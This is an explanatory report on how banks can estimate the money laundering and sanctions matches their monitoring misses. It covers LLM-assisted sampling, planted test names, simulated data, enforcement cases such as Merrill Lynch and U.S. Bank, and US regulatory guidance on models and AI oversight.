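Estimated share = model's share of "yes" answers − average of (model's answer − human answer) in the sample,

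where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is correct on average, however inaccurate the model is.

Suppose a language model reviews the 20,000 unflagged customers who scored just below the invented bank's threshold and marks 240 of them, or 1.2%, as suspicious. Investigators then review a random sample of 2,000 of these 20,000 customers without seeing the model's answers.

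| Random sample of 2,000 | Investigators: suspicious | Investigators: innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: suspicious | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Model: innocent | 1 | 1,979 | 1,980 |
| Total | 17 | 1,983 | 2,000 |

The model marked 20 customers in the sample and the investigators marked 17, so the model's share was too high by 3 / 2,000, or 0.15 percentage points. The corrected share is 1.2% − 0.15%, or 1.05%, which gives 210 misses among the 20,000. The bank would have estimated 170 from the human reviews alone.

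The main benefit of the model is a more precise estimate, with a typical error of about 22 customers, compared with 41 using only the human reviews. Without the model, the bank would need more than three times as many reviews to be as precise.

A less accurate model can make the estimate worse. If the model had marked 60 customers in the sample, including 44 innocent ones, the typical error would have been about 66. For rare cases, the basic method helps only if the model and the investigators disagree about fewer customers than there are true cases. The model in the example meets this condition, with 5 disagreements and 17 true cases. Among the 960,000 customers far below the threshold, where perhaps one in 10,000 is a launderer, the model would have to make fewer than one mistake per 10,000 customers. A later version of the method, PPI++, can give the model less weight when its answers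 are unreliable, but the bank then relies mostly on human reviews again.

The human answers must come from a random sample of the cases the bank wants to know about. If investigators review only the 240 customers the model flagged, they will find its false alarms but none of its misses, so a model that missed half the launderers could look as accurate as one that found them all.

Reusing decisions on old alerts would be cheaper but would cause a similar problem. Old alerts contain the kinds of laundering the bank already recognises, and the model probably makes fewer mistakes on those than on the kinds the bank has missed. The correction would then be too small, and the estimated recall would be too high. A stratified sample also works if the bank weights the results.

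As with plain sampling, the estimated number of misses will also be too low if investigators overlook launderers in the sample.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Key assumption | Estimated recall if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | Two lists of true cases that the bank can match | Being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other | Too high if both lists favour crude cases; too low if they favour different crimes |
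| Latent-class model | Answers from three detectors, or from two detectors in two groups | Errors are independent once the true answer is fixed | Usually too high, because the detectors miss the same cases |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | Known cases, plus data on everyone else | Known cases are a random draw from all true cases | Too high if the known cases came from alerts |
| Prediction-powered inference | Model answers for all cases and human answers for some | The human answers are correct and come from a random sample | Too high if people review only what the model marked, or overlook true cases |

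Few published studies use these methods to estimate undetected financial crime. Those described above concern regulators, company accounts and taxes, and none measures the recall of a bank's monitoring system. Banks may have run such studies privately, but they have little reason to publish an estimate of how many launderers they missed.

For a bank, prediction-powered inference has the safest assumption, because the bank can make sure that its sample is random. It can't control which customers the police investigate or which launderers fool every language model. Capture-recapture is still worth trying because it takes so little effort. If outside sources name 200 suspicious customers and the bank had reported only 20 of them, the bank should investigate why, even though its true recall may not be 10%.

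Using several methods is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because they can all overlook the same people. A launderer who moves money in a way nobody has thought to look for will probably be absent from the police list, look innocent to every language model and resemble none of the bank's known cases. Three methods could therefore all estimate recall at about 80% when the true figure is lower.

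## Planted test cases and checks on live systems

A bank that cannot find its missed cases can plant test cases. It invents a customer or payment that its system should flag, sends it through and sees whether anyone catches it. Because the bank knows the right answer for each planted case, it can calculate recall directly, but only for the kinds of cases it thought to plant.

Other checks need no true cases. They look for signs that a system has broken, such as payments that leave one database and never arrive in the next.

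### Following a planted case through the system

A planted case should start where a real one would. If a bank types a sanctioned name straight into its matching software, it tests only the software. If it adds a fictitious customer with that name to its core records, the case also has to get through the data feed, the alert queue and the reviewer. The bank then records how far each case gets. Suppose it plants 60:

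| Step | Cases that got this far |
|---|---|
| Entered in the core records | 60 |
| Arrived in the screening system | 59 |
| Raised an alert | 58 |
| Escalated by a reviewer | 57 |

The bank caught 57 of the 60 planted cases, or 95%. Of the three it missed, one points to the data feed, one to the matching or the threshold, and one to the reviewer.

With 60 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 86% to 99%. Finding 60 real cases would take much more work. If one in a thousand unflagged customers is a launderer, the bank would have to review about 60,000 of them.

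The interval accounts for chance but not for how the test names were chosen. If 50 of the planted names were spelled exactly as on the list and all three misses were among the ten with altered spellings, the bank caught 70% of the altered names. With only ten such names, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If most sanctioned people who approach the bank use a different spelling, the bank will probably catch far fewer than 95% of them.

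A bank that plants test cases in a live system has to ensure that no real money moves and that nobody files a report on a fictitious customer, while keeping reviewers from knowing which cases are fictitious. Testing a copy of the system avoids these risks, but the copy may have a complete sanctions list or a working data feed when the live system does not.

### How supervisors test sanctions screening

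Planted cases suit sanctions screening because governments publish the names that a filter has to find. Most firms also have little else to judge their filters by. According to *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 95% of firms that screen had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had found none among their payments. These firms can't judge from a lack of true matches whether their filters work.

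Several supervisors therefore give firms files of test names. Some names are copied exactly from the official lists, and others have small changes. Sweden's supervisor, Finansinspektionen, used 5,000 names from the UN and EU lists (*In-depth analysis of banks' systems for sanctions screening*, 2024). The Finnish test, described in FIN-FSA's *Thematic review concerning sanctions screening* (2026), changed names by removing or replacing a letter, and changed some dates of birth. AML Analytics (2025), which sells such tests, has published average scores from two rounds it ran with South Africa's central bank.

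| Country and year of test | Firms | Exact names | Altered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2014 | 30 | 83.1% | 69.9% |
| South Africa, 2017 | Not stated | 93.3% | 89.2% |
| Sweden, 2024 (customer screening) | 19 | 86.3% | 63.9% |
| Finland, 2025 | 17 | Four firms did poorly | Seven did well on customers, five on payments |

The Swedish average for exact names understates how well a typical bank did, because a few systems did very badly. Most found nearly every name, and the median was 99.3%. Detection rates for altered names varied much more, from 5.0% to 96.1%.

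Four of the Swedish banks with the weakest results used the same screening system and disputed those results. They said the system could test only names registered as customers, and that the test file lacked details needed for registration, such as which part of a name was the first name. If they are right, the file's format accounts for some of their misses. But Finansinspektionen also found differences between banks that used the same system, which suggests that settings and maintenance matter as well as the choice of software.

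A bank can raise its score on such a test by lowering its threshold, so supervisors also count alerts. For altered names, the Swedish systems raised an average of 7.1 alerts for each listed name they found, and one system raised almost 50.

An overall score can hide the fact that a screening system is missing a small list entirely. The Finnish file included nine names from a national asset-freezing list, and eight of the 17 firms detected these poorly or not at all. Because there were only nine names, the failures had little effect on the firms' total scores. A firm therefore needs a separate result for each list.

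The FCA ran its own tests as part of a wider review of more than 150 firms. Of the alerts raised, 90% identified the right party when the name was exact and 75% when it was slightly different. Taken literally, these are shares of alerts rather than of planted names, so a name that raised no alert would not lower them. The faults that the FCA found are more informative:

- Titles such as honorifics lowered some match scores below the threshold.
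- Some systems excluded one-word names, or names containing digits, by default.
- Some long names exceeded a character limit and failed without raising an alert.

In several cases, the firm had to ask its vendor why a name had not produced an alert.

Some faults were easier to fix. *Feedback from sanctions thematic questionnaire and screening systems examinations*, published in 2023 by Jersey's regulator, the JFSC, reports problems at four of the 23 firms tested. Three were using an outdated version of a screening tool, and the fourth was not using fuzzy matching.

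Other supervisors have published less detail. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) tested 30 institutions for its *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021) but published global benchmarks instead of the institutions' average results. The Dutch central bank, DNB, tested 31 banks and payment institutions. In Estonia, Finantsinspektsioon (2025) reported generally good results, although some systems needed more work.

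These figures cannot be used to rank countries, because each supervisor alters names in its own way. They may also overstate how well screening works on real customers, because a missing letter is easier to match than many of the Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names in Huyut's experiment. The Swedish and Finnish tests also ran in test environments, so they did not check whether every real customer reaches the filter or whether reviewers handle alerts correctly. At Bank of Scotland, for example, a reviewer cleared a customer despite having a true match on screen.

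Repeating a test can make it less reliable, because firms that expect a certain kind of alteration can adjust their settings to catch it. South Africa's higher scores in 2017 probably reflect better filters, but such adjustments could also have contributed.

### Why laundering is harder to plant

A bank can plant fake money launderers too. It could create a fictitious shop that deposits $9,000 in cash every day and sends the money abroad every Friday. But there is no official list of laundering methods to copy, so the tester has to rely on methods that the police or other banks have already discovered, and these are often the ones the bank's rules were written to catch.

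If some launderers use methods that the tester doesn't know about, then

Overall recall = share using known methods × recall for known methods + share using other methods × recall for other methods.

Suppose 60% of launderers use known methods and the bank catches 95% of them, but it catches only 10% of the other 40%. Its overall recall is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10%, or 61%. A planted test can measure only the 95% figure.

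The fictitious customers must also be realistic. A real shop pays rent, wages and suppliers. If the planted shop only launders money, a machine-learning model may flag it because it lacks these ordinary payments, which would make measured recall too high.

A bank learns more when its system fails a planted test than when it passes one. If a simple cash scheme goes through without an alert, the bank has found a gap it can fix. If the system catches the scheme, the bank has learned little about whether it would catch launderers who use other methods.

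### Simulated laundering data

Researchers can also simulate an entire payment network and put launderers in it. AMLSim, an early simulator from IBM, assigns typical payment patterns to accounts. In a "fan-out", one account pays many others, and in a "cycle", the money returns to where it started. AMLSim also assigns fan-outs to innocent accounts, since an employer paying wages produces the same pattern. Östman and colleagues point out that AMLSim's network is closed, so no money enters or leaves it. The simulator also concentrates on the middle stage of laundering, in which criminals move money around to hide its origin.

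IBM's later AMLworld adds the stages in which criminal money enters the financial system and launderers spend it. IBM released six AMLworld datasets in three sizes. Each size has one version with a low share of illicit transactions and one with a high share. IBM did not release the software that generated the datasets, and Östman and colleagues say it is unclear how IBM chose the settings.

The AMLGENTEX simulator extends AMLSim. The user chooses the number of accounts and how unevenly connections are spread among them, because a few accounts in a real network have very many connections. The program then fits ordinary and laundering patterns onto this network. Each account receives a monthly income based on Swedish salary statistics and is more likely to spend when its balance is above its recent average. Launderers can also receive and spend cash that the simulated bank cannot observe.

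AMLGENTEX draws the amount of each payment from a bell curve, with one curve for ordinary payments and another for laundering. The user decides how far apart the curves are. A simple rule can catch launderers by amount if the curves are far apart, but not if they overlap. A model's recall on such data therefore depends partly on the user's setting. AMLGENTEX can also adjust its settings towards a target false-alarm rate. A bank that uses this option cannot treat the resulting rate as a prediction for its own customers.

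Banks' rules also typically use more kinds of data than synthetic datasets contain, according to Tariq and colleagues, who have access to transactions from some of the largest European banks. They could not use such rules to narrow down the accounts in IBM's data, so they instead removed accounts that looked legitimate, such as those with very many transactions.

The SynthAML dataset contains 16 million artificial transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated by a statistical model fitted to transactions from the Danish bank Spar Nord. This should preserve more of how real customers behave. However, like other data based on alerts, it probably contains little about launderers who never triggered one.

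Simulated data are most useful for comparisons. Researchers can give a model the whole network, then only the part one bank would have, and count how many more launderers it misses. They can also test whether a new version still catches the schemes the old one caught. Even these comparisons may not hold for real payments, as TRACK's results on the real interbank network showed.

### Inserted weapons at airports

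Airports use planted cases to test the people who examine X-ray images of luggage. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the scan of a real passenger's bag. After the screener stops the bag or lets it pass, the software displays a message showing that the weapon was artificial and whether the screener caught it. The airport can use these results to calculate each screener's hit rate. The inserted images also make weapons seem less rare, which may help screeners notice real ones.

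A bank could insert artificial alerts into its review queue in the same way. At half an hour each, 60 alerts would take 30 hours to review, a small addition to the invented bank's 20,000. They would be harder to disguise than an image in a suitcase, because an investigator who looks up a fictitious company won't find it in any public register. The bank could instead reuse old alerts on real customers, but reviewers might find the earlier decision in the files.

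Inserting a weapon into an X-ray image tests only the screener. The software adds the weapon after the machine has scanned the bag, so the test does not show whether the machine would have produced a clear image of a real one. Similarly, planting an artificial alert at a bank does not test whether the bank's system misses launderers. To test the whole process, an airport can send a tester through the checkpoint with a dummy weapon, and a bank can add a fictitious customer to its core records.

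### Counting records in and out

A bank can check a data feed by counting the records that leave the source each day and the records that arrive, then explaining any difference. This check, called reconciliation, would have exposed the missing wires at UBS.

Counts can match by accident, for example if the feed drops one payment and sends another twice. Comparing the total amounts as well will usually expose this. The bank should also make the comparison separately for each product, so that the average does not hide a large gap in a small product.

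Reconciliation does not detect missing or wrong information in a payment, such as a blank field for the recipient's country. The bank can count blank fields, but that count will not catch a wrong country that looks valid. Reconciliation also misses a product that nobody connected to the feed. To find one, the bank has to start from a record that covers every product, such as its general ledger.

In a 2022 JFSC survey in Jersey, 19 of 65 firms did not reconcile their data feeds. The FCA describes a wholesale bank where a failed feed left transactions unscreened for an extended period. A later internal review found the failure, which routine monitoring had missed.

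A bank should also compare the names loaded into its sanctions filter with the official list, because the FCA found errors and omissions in lists that vendors supplied. This check would have exposed Starling's gap on the first day.

### Daily test names

A bank can enter a sanctioned name every morning and raise an alarm if the filter doesn't respond. This catches a filter that has stopped running or whose alerts no longer reach the queue. If the name's spelling is slightly changed, the test can also catch a threshold that is much too high.

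Using the same name every day is a weak test of the list. If half the list is missing but the test name is in the other half, the filter will pass every time. With a different name drawn at random each day, the chance of that filter passing seven days in a row is 1 in 128. Small gaps take much longer to find. If 1% of the names are missing, the bank would need 299 days to have a 95% chance of drawing a missing name, so comparing the lists directly is better.

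A planted name also tests only the route it follows. If the bank enters it as a new customer, the test won't detect that the filter has stopped checking foreign payments.

### Alarms on falling alert numbers

A steady flow of false alarms at least shows that a rule is still running. Suppose a rule raises an average of 100 alerts a week. If alerts arise independently, the weekly number will typically vary by about 10, the square root of the average. The bank could set a warning for when the number drops to 70, which is below the average by three times that variation. If a changed code stops the rule from finding anything, the warning will go off in the first week.

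The same alarm would almost never detect a feed that loses 5% of payments at random. The average number of alerts would fall to 95, well within normal variation. The bank would have to add up about 36 weeks of alerts to see the shortfall as clearly, and more in practice, because holidays and paydays make the numbers vary more.

Rules that seldom raise alerts are harder to monitor. A rule that averages one alert a month will raise none in about one of every 20 three-month periods, even when it works correctly. A rule that was faulty from its first day causes no fall in alerts, so this control cannot detect it.

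### Drift measures

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or the scores it produces. Banks often measure it with the population stability index. They divide the scores or another quantity into bands and compare the share of customers in each band with an earlier period:

Index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

The index is zero if nothing has changed. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as a small change. This can be a mistake when the important cases are rare:

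| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 94% | 0.002 |
| Medium | 8% | 5% | 0.014 |
| High | 2% | 1% | 0.007 |

The index is only 0.023, too low to indicate a problem, but the high band has halved. If the bank raises alerts only on high scores, it has lost half its alerts. An alarm on the number of alerts would catch this.

Drift measures are better at catching changes that affect many customers, such as a feed that starts sending amounts in cents instead of dollars. They also pick up harmless changes, such as the launch of a popular new account. They are unlikely to detect launderers changing their methods. If one customer in a thousand is a launderer, all the launderers could change their behaviour without shifting any band's share of customers by more than 0.1 percentage points.

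### Running two systems side by side

Before replacing a system, a bank can run the old and new versions on the same payments and investigate every customer that either one flags. The results might look like this:

| Flagged by | Customers | True cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems | 600 | 300 |
| Old system only | 400 | 20 |
| New system only | 200 | 60 |

The old system caught 320 true cases and the new one 360. Both had the same launderers to find, so the unknown total cancels out when the bank compares their recall:

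New recall / old recall = 360 / 320 = 1.125.

The new system's recall is 12.5% higher than the old system's in relative terms, however many launderers there are. With 400 in total, recall would rise from 80% to 90%, and with 4,000, from 8% to 9%. A parallel run can therefore show that a new system catches a larger share of launderers than the old one, but not how large that share is.

The bank should look closely at the 20 cases that only the old system caught. If most involve the same kind of scheme, the bank can keep the old rule that detects it. Reviewers should not know which system flagged a customer, since they may expect the new one to be right.

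A parallel run cannot reveal launderers that both systems miss, and if both receive the same incomplete feed, neither will flag the missing payments. It also cannot catch faults that appear after the bank switches off the old system. Later updates need their own tests, but seven of the 65 firms in the Jersey survey did not test changes to their screening tools before deploying them.

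## How measuring misses affects a firm's legal position

A test that finds missed cases also creates a record of them. If a bank's new system catches 60 launderers that the old one missed, the bank has to report them, and a regulator can later ask how long the old system had been missing people like them. In 2026 the brokerage Merrill Lynch paid a penalty in a case based largely on its own tests.

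### Merrill Lynch's 20-point threshold

Merrill relied on Event Processor, a program run by its parent company, Bank of America. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) describes how the program grouped related alerts from monitoring software and employees, then gave each group a risk score. Groups with 20 points or more went to investigators. The others stayed in the system in case new alerts raised their scores, but alerts "retired" without an investigation after 13 months. The SEC did not say whether the program used fixed rules or a trained model.

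Merrill and the bank regularly sampled groups below the 20-point threshold to estimate their "SAR yield", the share that would lead to a suspicious activity report if someone investigated. From at least April 2020, the samples showed high yields for certain groups, sometimes higher than for groups above the threshold. Such a result weakens a firm's excuse that it lacks the staff to investigate more groups. For example, if investigators reviewed 1,000 groups with a 10% yield and ignored 1,000 with a 30% yield, switching to the second set would let them file 300 reports instead of 100 for the same amount of work.

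The threshold stayed at 20 until December 2023. Merrill failed to report activity involving hundreds of millions of dollars. This included transactions by people named in earlier reports and cash transactions that customers appeared to have split up to avoid reporting rules.

The SEC used the samples to show that Merrill had the "reason to suspect" that triggers the duty to report. No court has tested that inference, because Merrill settled without admitting the findings. A sample can show that 30% of a set of groups deserve a report without showing which ones. The SEC's reasoning is persuasive in Merrill's case because every group already contained at least one alert and Merrill could have reviewed them all. It would be much less persuasive for the invented bank, whose sample found three misses among 3,000 unflagged customers. That bank must report those three, but it cannot reasonably investigate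 all 980,000 to find the rest.

Merrill paid $7.5 million and accepted a censure in its third settlement with the SEC over unfiled reports. Bank of America told Private Banker International that it maintains "rigorous anti-money laundering practices".

In December 2024, the OCC criticized Bank of America's thresholds, and the criticism appears to concern the same 20-point line. The bank neither admitted nor denied it. The OCC's *Consent Order* now requires the bank to measure at least some of its misses. The bank must test its thresholds periodically and have independent reviewers validate its data and models. It must then tell its board in writing about every instance in which a fault kept potentially suspicious activity from being reviewed.

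### Why a firm might prefer not to know

A cautious lawyer could read the Merrill order and advise other firms to stop sampling. If a firm finds a gap, it has to pay for repairs, a look-back and more investigators. If it never looks, it pays only if someone else finds the gap. Let C be the cost of putting things right, p the chance that a regulator discovers the gap, and F the fine. Assuming the repairs cost the same later, ignorance is cheaper on average unless

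F > C × (1 − p) / p.

If repairs cost $10 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine would have to exceed $90 million to make testing cheaper than not testing. If the chance is 50%, it would have to exceed only $10 million. This calculation understates the cost of not testing, since a look-back gets more expensive with every year of unreviewed payments. It also leaves out the crimes that the firm helps to conceal. But it shows why modest fines do little to encourage testing when regulators rarely find gaps themselves.

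U.S. Bank's officers understood the risk of keeping such records. In December 2009, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned that a "regulator could very easily argue" that its below-the-line tests should lead to more investigations. The bank stopped the tests in 2012, and FinCEN concluded that it stopped them because they kept revealing the problem. In 2013, the chief compliance officer removed references to the alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

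FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty on the bank in 2018 and used its decision to stop testing as evidence. In US civil cases about money-laundering controls, a "willful" violation includes reckless disregard and willful blindness, so the government does not have to prove that a bank knew it was breaking the law. Managers can also be personally liable. FinCEN found that Michael LaFontaine, a senior risk officer at the bank, had ignored warnings about the caps from subordinates and regulators. He agreed to pay $450,000, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

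A cynic could conclude from the U.S. Bank case that it is safer not to test, because a bank that has never sampled below its threshold has no alarming results to suppress. The law partly closes this loophole by requiring banks to arrange independent testing of their anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN also faulted U.S. Bank on independent testing. The OCC had recommended independent validation of the monitoring software, but the bank relied on an employee whose main job was to run it. Still, a general duty to test does not necessarily require a bank to estimate its recall. The bank might check that data arrive and rules run as designed without ever reviewing an unflagged customer.

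A firm takes a serious risk if it hides information that a regulator has asked for. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million in July 2026 for withholding information about its relationships with a law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak. The penalty was not for the underlying conduct. It gives firms a good reason to hand over any test results they have, but no reason to run tests if they have none.

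The Merrill order itself gives firms little reason to stop measuring if they are willing to act on the results. The SEC penalised Merrill for failing to file reports after its sampling had shown a problem for more than three years. It did not criticise the sampling. A firm that had lowered its threshold within a few months and reviewed the older groups would have been in a much stronger position.

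The order does not specify how quickly firms must act or how high a yield they can tolerate. Almost any threshold will have some reportable cases below it, and a firm cannot tell from the order whether a 2% yield there is acceptable. FinCEN has proposed acting against banks with properly established programmes generally only for a "significant or systemic failure" (Subject to Inquiry, *Old Wine New Bottles*, 2026), but that phrase does not set a number either.

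### Credit for finding and disclosing misses

A bank that tests a machine-learning model alongside its old rules may unintentionally find evidence of gaps in those rules. In the *Joint Statement on Innovative Efforts to Combat Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* (2018), the Federal Reserve, FinCEN, the OCC and two other US agencies told banks that a pilot programme that exposes gaps will not necessarily lead to supervisory action. The statement was still on the Federal Reserve's website in May 2026, with no notice of withdrawal.

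The protection is weak. The phrase "not necessarily" leaves the decision to the regulator, and the agencies said the statement did not change any legal requirement. The statement is about pilots of new methods, whereas Merrill's samples were routine checks on a system already in use. The SEC did not sign it, so a brokerage cannot rely on it in an SEC case.

Cooperation credit is less predictable. The SEC considered Merrill's cooperation and its repairs, which included lowering the threshold, reviewing old groups and filing late reports. It did not disclose how much these reduced the penalty, so another firm cannot predict how much the same steps would reduce its own.

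An earlier Merrill case suggests that the reward may be small. From 2009 to 2019, the firm applied the $25,000 reporting minimum for national banks instead of the $5,000 minimum for brokers. It failed to file about 1,500 reports before it discovered and corrected the mistake, according to FINRA. Bank of America said it had reported the matter to regulators after an internal review. The SEC and FINRA still fined Merrill $6 million each (InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch smacked with $12 million penalty for reporting violations* (2023)). The SEC's fine was thus $6 million for an error the firm found itself, compared with $7.5 million in the later case for misses it had known about for years. The SEC did not publish the number of missing reports in the later case, so the two cases may differ greatly in size. Even so, a compliance officer would struggle to use these figures to argue for a testing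 budget.

The benefit of finding misses is clearer in sanctions law. Under OFAC's enforcement guidelines, voluntary disclosure generally cuts the starting point for a penalty by about half. To qualify, the firm must disclose the violation before OFAC or another agency learns of it, so it has to find its misses early. Apple had disclosed the SIS payments and settled for less than 1% of the legal maximum, although OFAC normally seeks far less than the maximum in cases it does not consider egregious.

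Not knowing about missed cases also protects a firm less under sanctions law, where it can be liable even if it suspected nothing. Finding a forbidden payment doesn't create the violation, but it does create a duty to respond, because OFAC can treat a firm more harshly if it knew about a problem and carried on. With money laundering, whether a bank broke the law depends partly on what it knew, and reviewing a sample can give it that knowledge. Firms therefore have the strongest incentive to measure misses in sanctions screening, where they can also do so most cheaply by planting test names.

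### Defensive reports and closed accounts

Stronger penalties for misses would make testing more attractive, but they could also make banks report almost everything. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models this problem. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer and get an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The bank pays a fine if investigators uncover laundering that it did not report, but reporting an innocent customer costs it only the expense of filing.

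Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. Monitoring costs $1 per transfer, a report costs $100, and investigators uncover 1% of the laundering that a monitoring bank leaves unreported. The model then gives these results:

| Fine per uncovered miss | What the bank does | Recall | Reports that concern laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Does not monitor | 0% | No reports |
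| About $131,000 to $8.9 million | Reports only suspicious transfers | 90% | 8.3% |
| Higher | Reports every transfer | 100% | 1% |

The bank in the last row has perfect recall, but its reports do not distinguish launderers from anyone else, so investigators do no better than if it had reported nobody. With the same average effort, they prosecute about 7.5 times as many launderers in the middle row as in the last. Takáts suggests lowering excessive fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

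The model is much simpler than reality. Real banks receive more than two kinds of signal, and regulators usually punish banks for a failing programme rather than fine them for each miss. Takáts found that US fines and reports had risen while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen, which fits the model but could have other causes.

Italian evidence is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks after inspections with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Supervision can therefore raise recall without just adding low-quality reports, at least at the level of pressure Italian banks faced. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*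 (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) complicates this with a model in which reducing both false alarms and misses can weaken deterrence of crime.

Defensive reporting also distorts the tests. A SAR yield measures how often investigators file, so if they file whenever they are in doubt, a sample below the threshold will seem to contain many misses. If the bank then lowers its threshold, investigators file more doubtful reports, and the next sample again seems to justify lowering it further.

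A bank can also reduce its risk of misses by closing the accounts of customers who are expensive to monitor. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on "de-risking" identified small money transmitters and charities working in dangerous countries among those most affected, although it found that profitability was a leading reason for the closures. A launderer whose account is closed can still open another elsewhere, and recall does not measure the harm to innocent customers who lose their accounts.

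In September 2026, US regulators clarified that banks may tell a customer that an account closure could relate to suspected fraud, and may ask about the purpose of a payment, as long as they do not reveal that a report exists. A bank that asks the customer first may learn that it does not need to file a report or close the account.

### Judging reports by their usefulness

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, argues that regulators should stop pressing banks to catch everything. Its July 2024 *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* proposes judging monitoring mainly by whether it gives the authorities useful information about serious crime. The group thinks a system that aims for 100% recall of past reports is likely to be ineffective, because many of those reports were defensive.

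The group cites German figures for 2022, when the country's financial intelligence unit received 337,186 reports and forwarded 15.3% of them to law enforcement. Feedback showed that 95% of the resulting cases closed without a prosecution. These figures support the complaint about volume, but a case can close because the police lack time or evidence, and a report can help an investigation that never reaches court.

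The Wolfsberg Group suggests that when banks get no feedback on a report, they judge it by signs such as whether it exposes a network or concerns a priority crime. Its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, applies the same thinking to machine learning. The group says a new system need not find everything the old one did if the cases it finds are better, and that senior managers should agree in advance how much suspicious activity they are willing to miss. It also considers running old and new systems side by side outdated and prefers tests on historical data.

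Much of this is sensible, and it would discourage the behaviour in the last row of Takáts's model. But large banks also have an interest in a standard that makes misses easier to defend, and usefulness is a form of precision. Suppose a bank files 1,000 reports a year, of which 100 are useful, then installs a new system and files 400, of which 90 are useful. The useful share rises from 10% to 22.5%, and the police have far less to read. But the useful share would be the same whether the bank now catches 45% of the useful cases, because there were 200 to find, or 4.5%, because there were 2,000.

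The group includes recall among its measures, but defines it over known cases, which exclude launderers nobody has found. It suggests looking for misses by studying reports that began with another source, such as an employee's referral. It doubts that lowering a threshold by 10% will reveal much, and prefers to use below-the-line reviews to try out entirely new models. It also advises banks that switch off a monitoring rule to keep checking that they have not lost anything important. These are reasonable ways to find gaps, but without a random sample a bank cannot tell what share of useful cases it misses.

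A bank could combine the two aims by grading each miss in a random sample for its likely value to the police. Regulators could then tolerate a threshold that misses many trivial reports, but insist on action when the sample contains serious cases. But useful cases are even rarer than suspicious ones. If one miss in ten would have made a useful report, and a sample of 3,000 customers contains three misses on average, only about a quarter of such samples would include a useful one.

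## What regulators require of automated checks

Regulators in the main financial centres require banks to test their automated checks, but mostly let each bank decide whether its tests look for missed cases. They differ on whether their rules cover language models and on who must vouch for a system. Much of what they publish is guidance rather than law. A US bank that fails to report a suspicious payment may have broken a federal rule, but no federal rule requires it to estimate how many such payments it has missed.

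### US guidance on models

In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on model risk management, a bank's process for testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. In 2021, they added a statement on how the guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the guidance and withdrew the statement, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

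The new guidance covers model validation, which includes checking that a model's design makes sense and comparing its output with what happened. The comparison works well for a lending model because the bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. For a monitoring model, the bank can complete the comparison without discovering any missed cases, because it doesn't learn which unflagged customers should have been flagged.

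The guidance also leaves out much of the software used to detect financial crime. Its definition of a model excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as well, which they consider too new and fast-changing. Suppose a bank uses fixed rules to raise alerts, a trained model to rank them and a language-model agent to close the least suspicious ones. The guidance would cover only the ranking model, although the rules and the agent can also miss money laundering.

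The guidance has little force even where it applies. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC (2026) has promised not to criticise banks for not following it.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports removing language models from a framework that did not suit them and was slowing their adoption, but objects that regulators put nothing in its place. It predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and monitor their language models, and that banks will have to answer without knowing what examiners consider adequate. The article also says GAO had found that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule, despite being called guidance.

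The change may matter less for missed cases than this criticism suggests, because the 2011 guidance did not call for banks to estimate recall either. Its main benefit was requiring someone independent of a model's developers to challenge their work, and a bank can still require that for a language model.

### What examiners may ask about AI

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI, which the Trump administration now calls "Super Intelligence". The OCC considers the framework most applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers other models. The framework's sixteen components include testing, performance monitoring and human control.

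The OCC's supervisory framework distinguishes two kinds of human control, as explained in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). With a human "in the loop", a person approves each output before the bank uses it. With a human "on the loop", a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. If an agent closes 15,000 alerts a year, a person in the loop must approve all 15,000 closures. A supervisor on the loop might instead track the share of alerts the agent closes each week, while most closures take effect without anyone reading them.

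The OCC suggests that banks base the level of human control on factors such as the potential consequences, the system's autonomy, the number of decisions and how reversible they are. A bank that applied these factors could underestimate the danger of missed cases and rate automatic closure of alerts as low-risk, because a wrongly closed alert harms none of its honest customers and staff could in principle reopen it. However, staff have little reason to reopen a closed alert.

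The provision on performance monitoring is more useful because it suggests tracking rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. For example, an agent that decides 99% of the invented bank's 20,000 alerts correctly makes 200 mistakes. If all 200 mistakes are closing alerts on real launderers, the agent misses a fifth of the 1,000 launderers in the queue.

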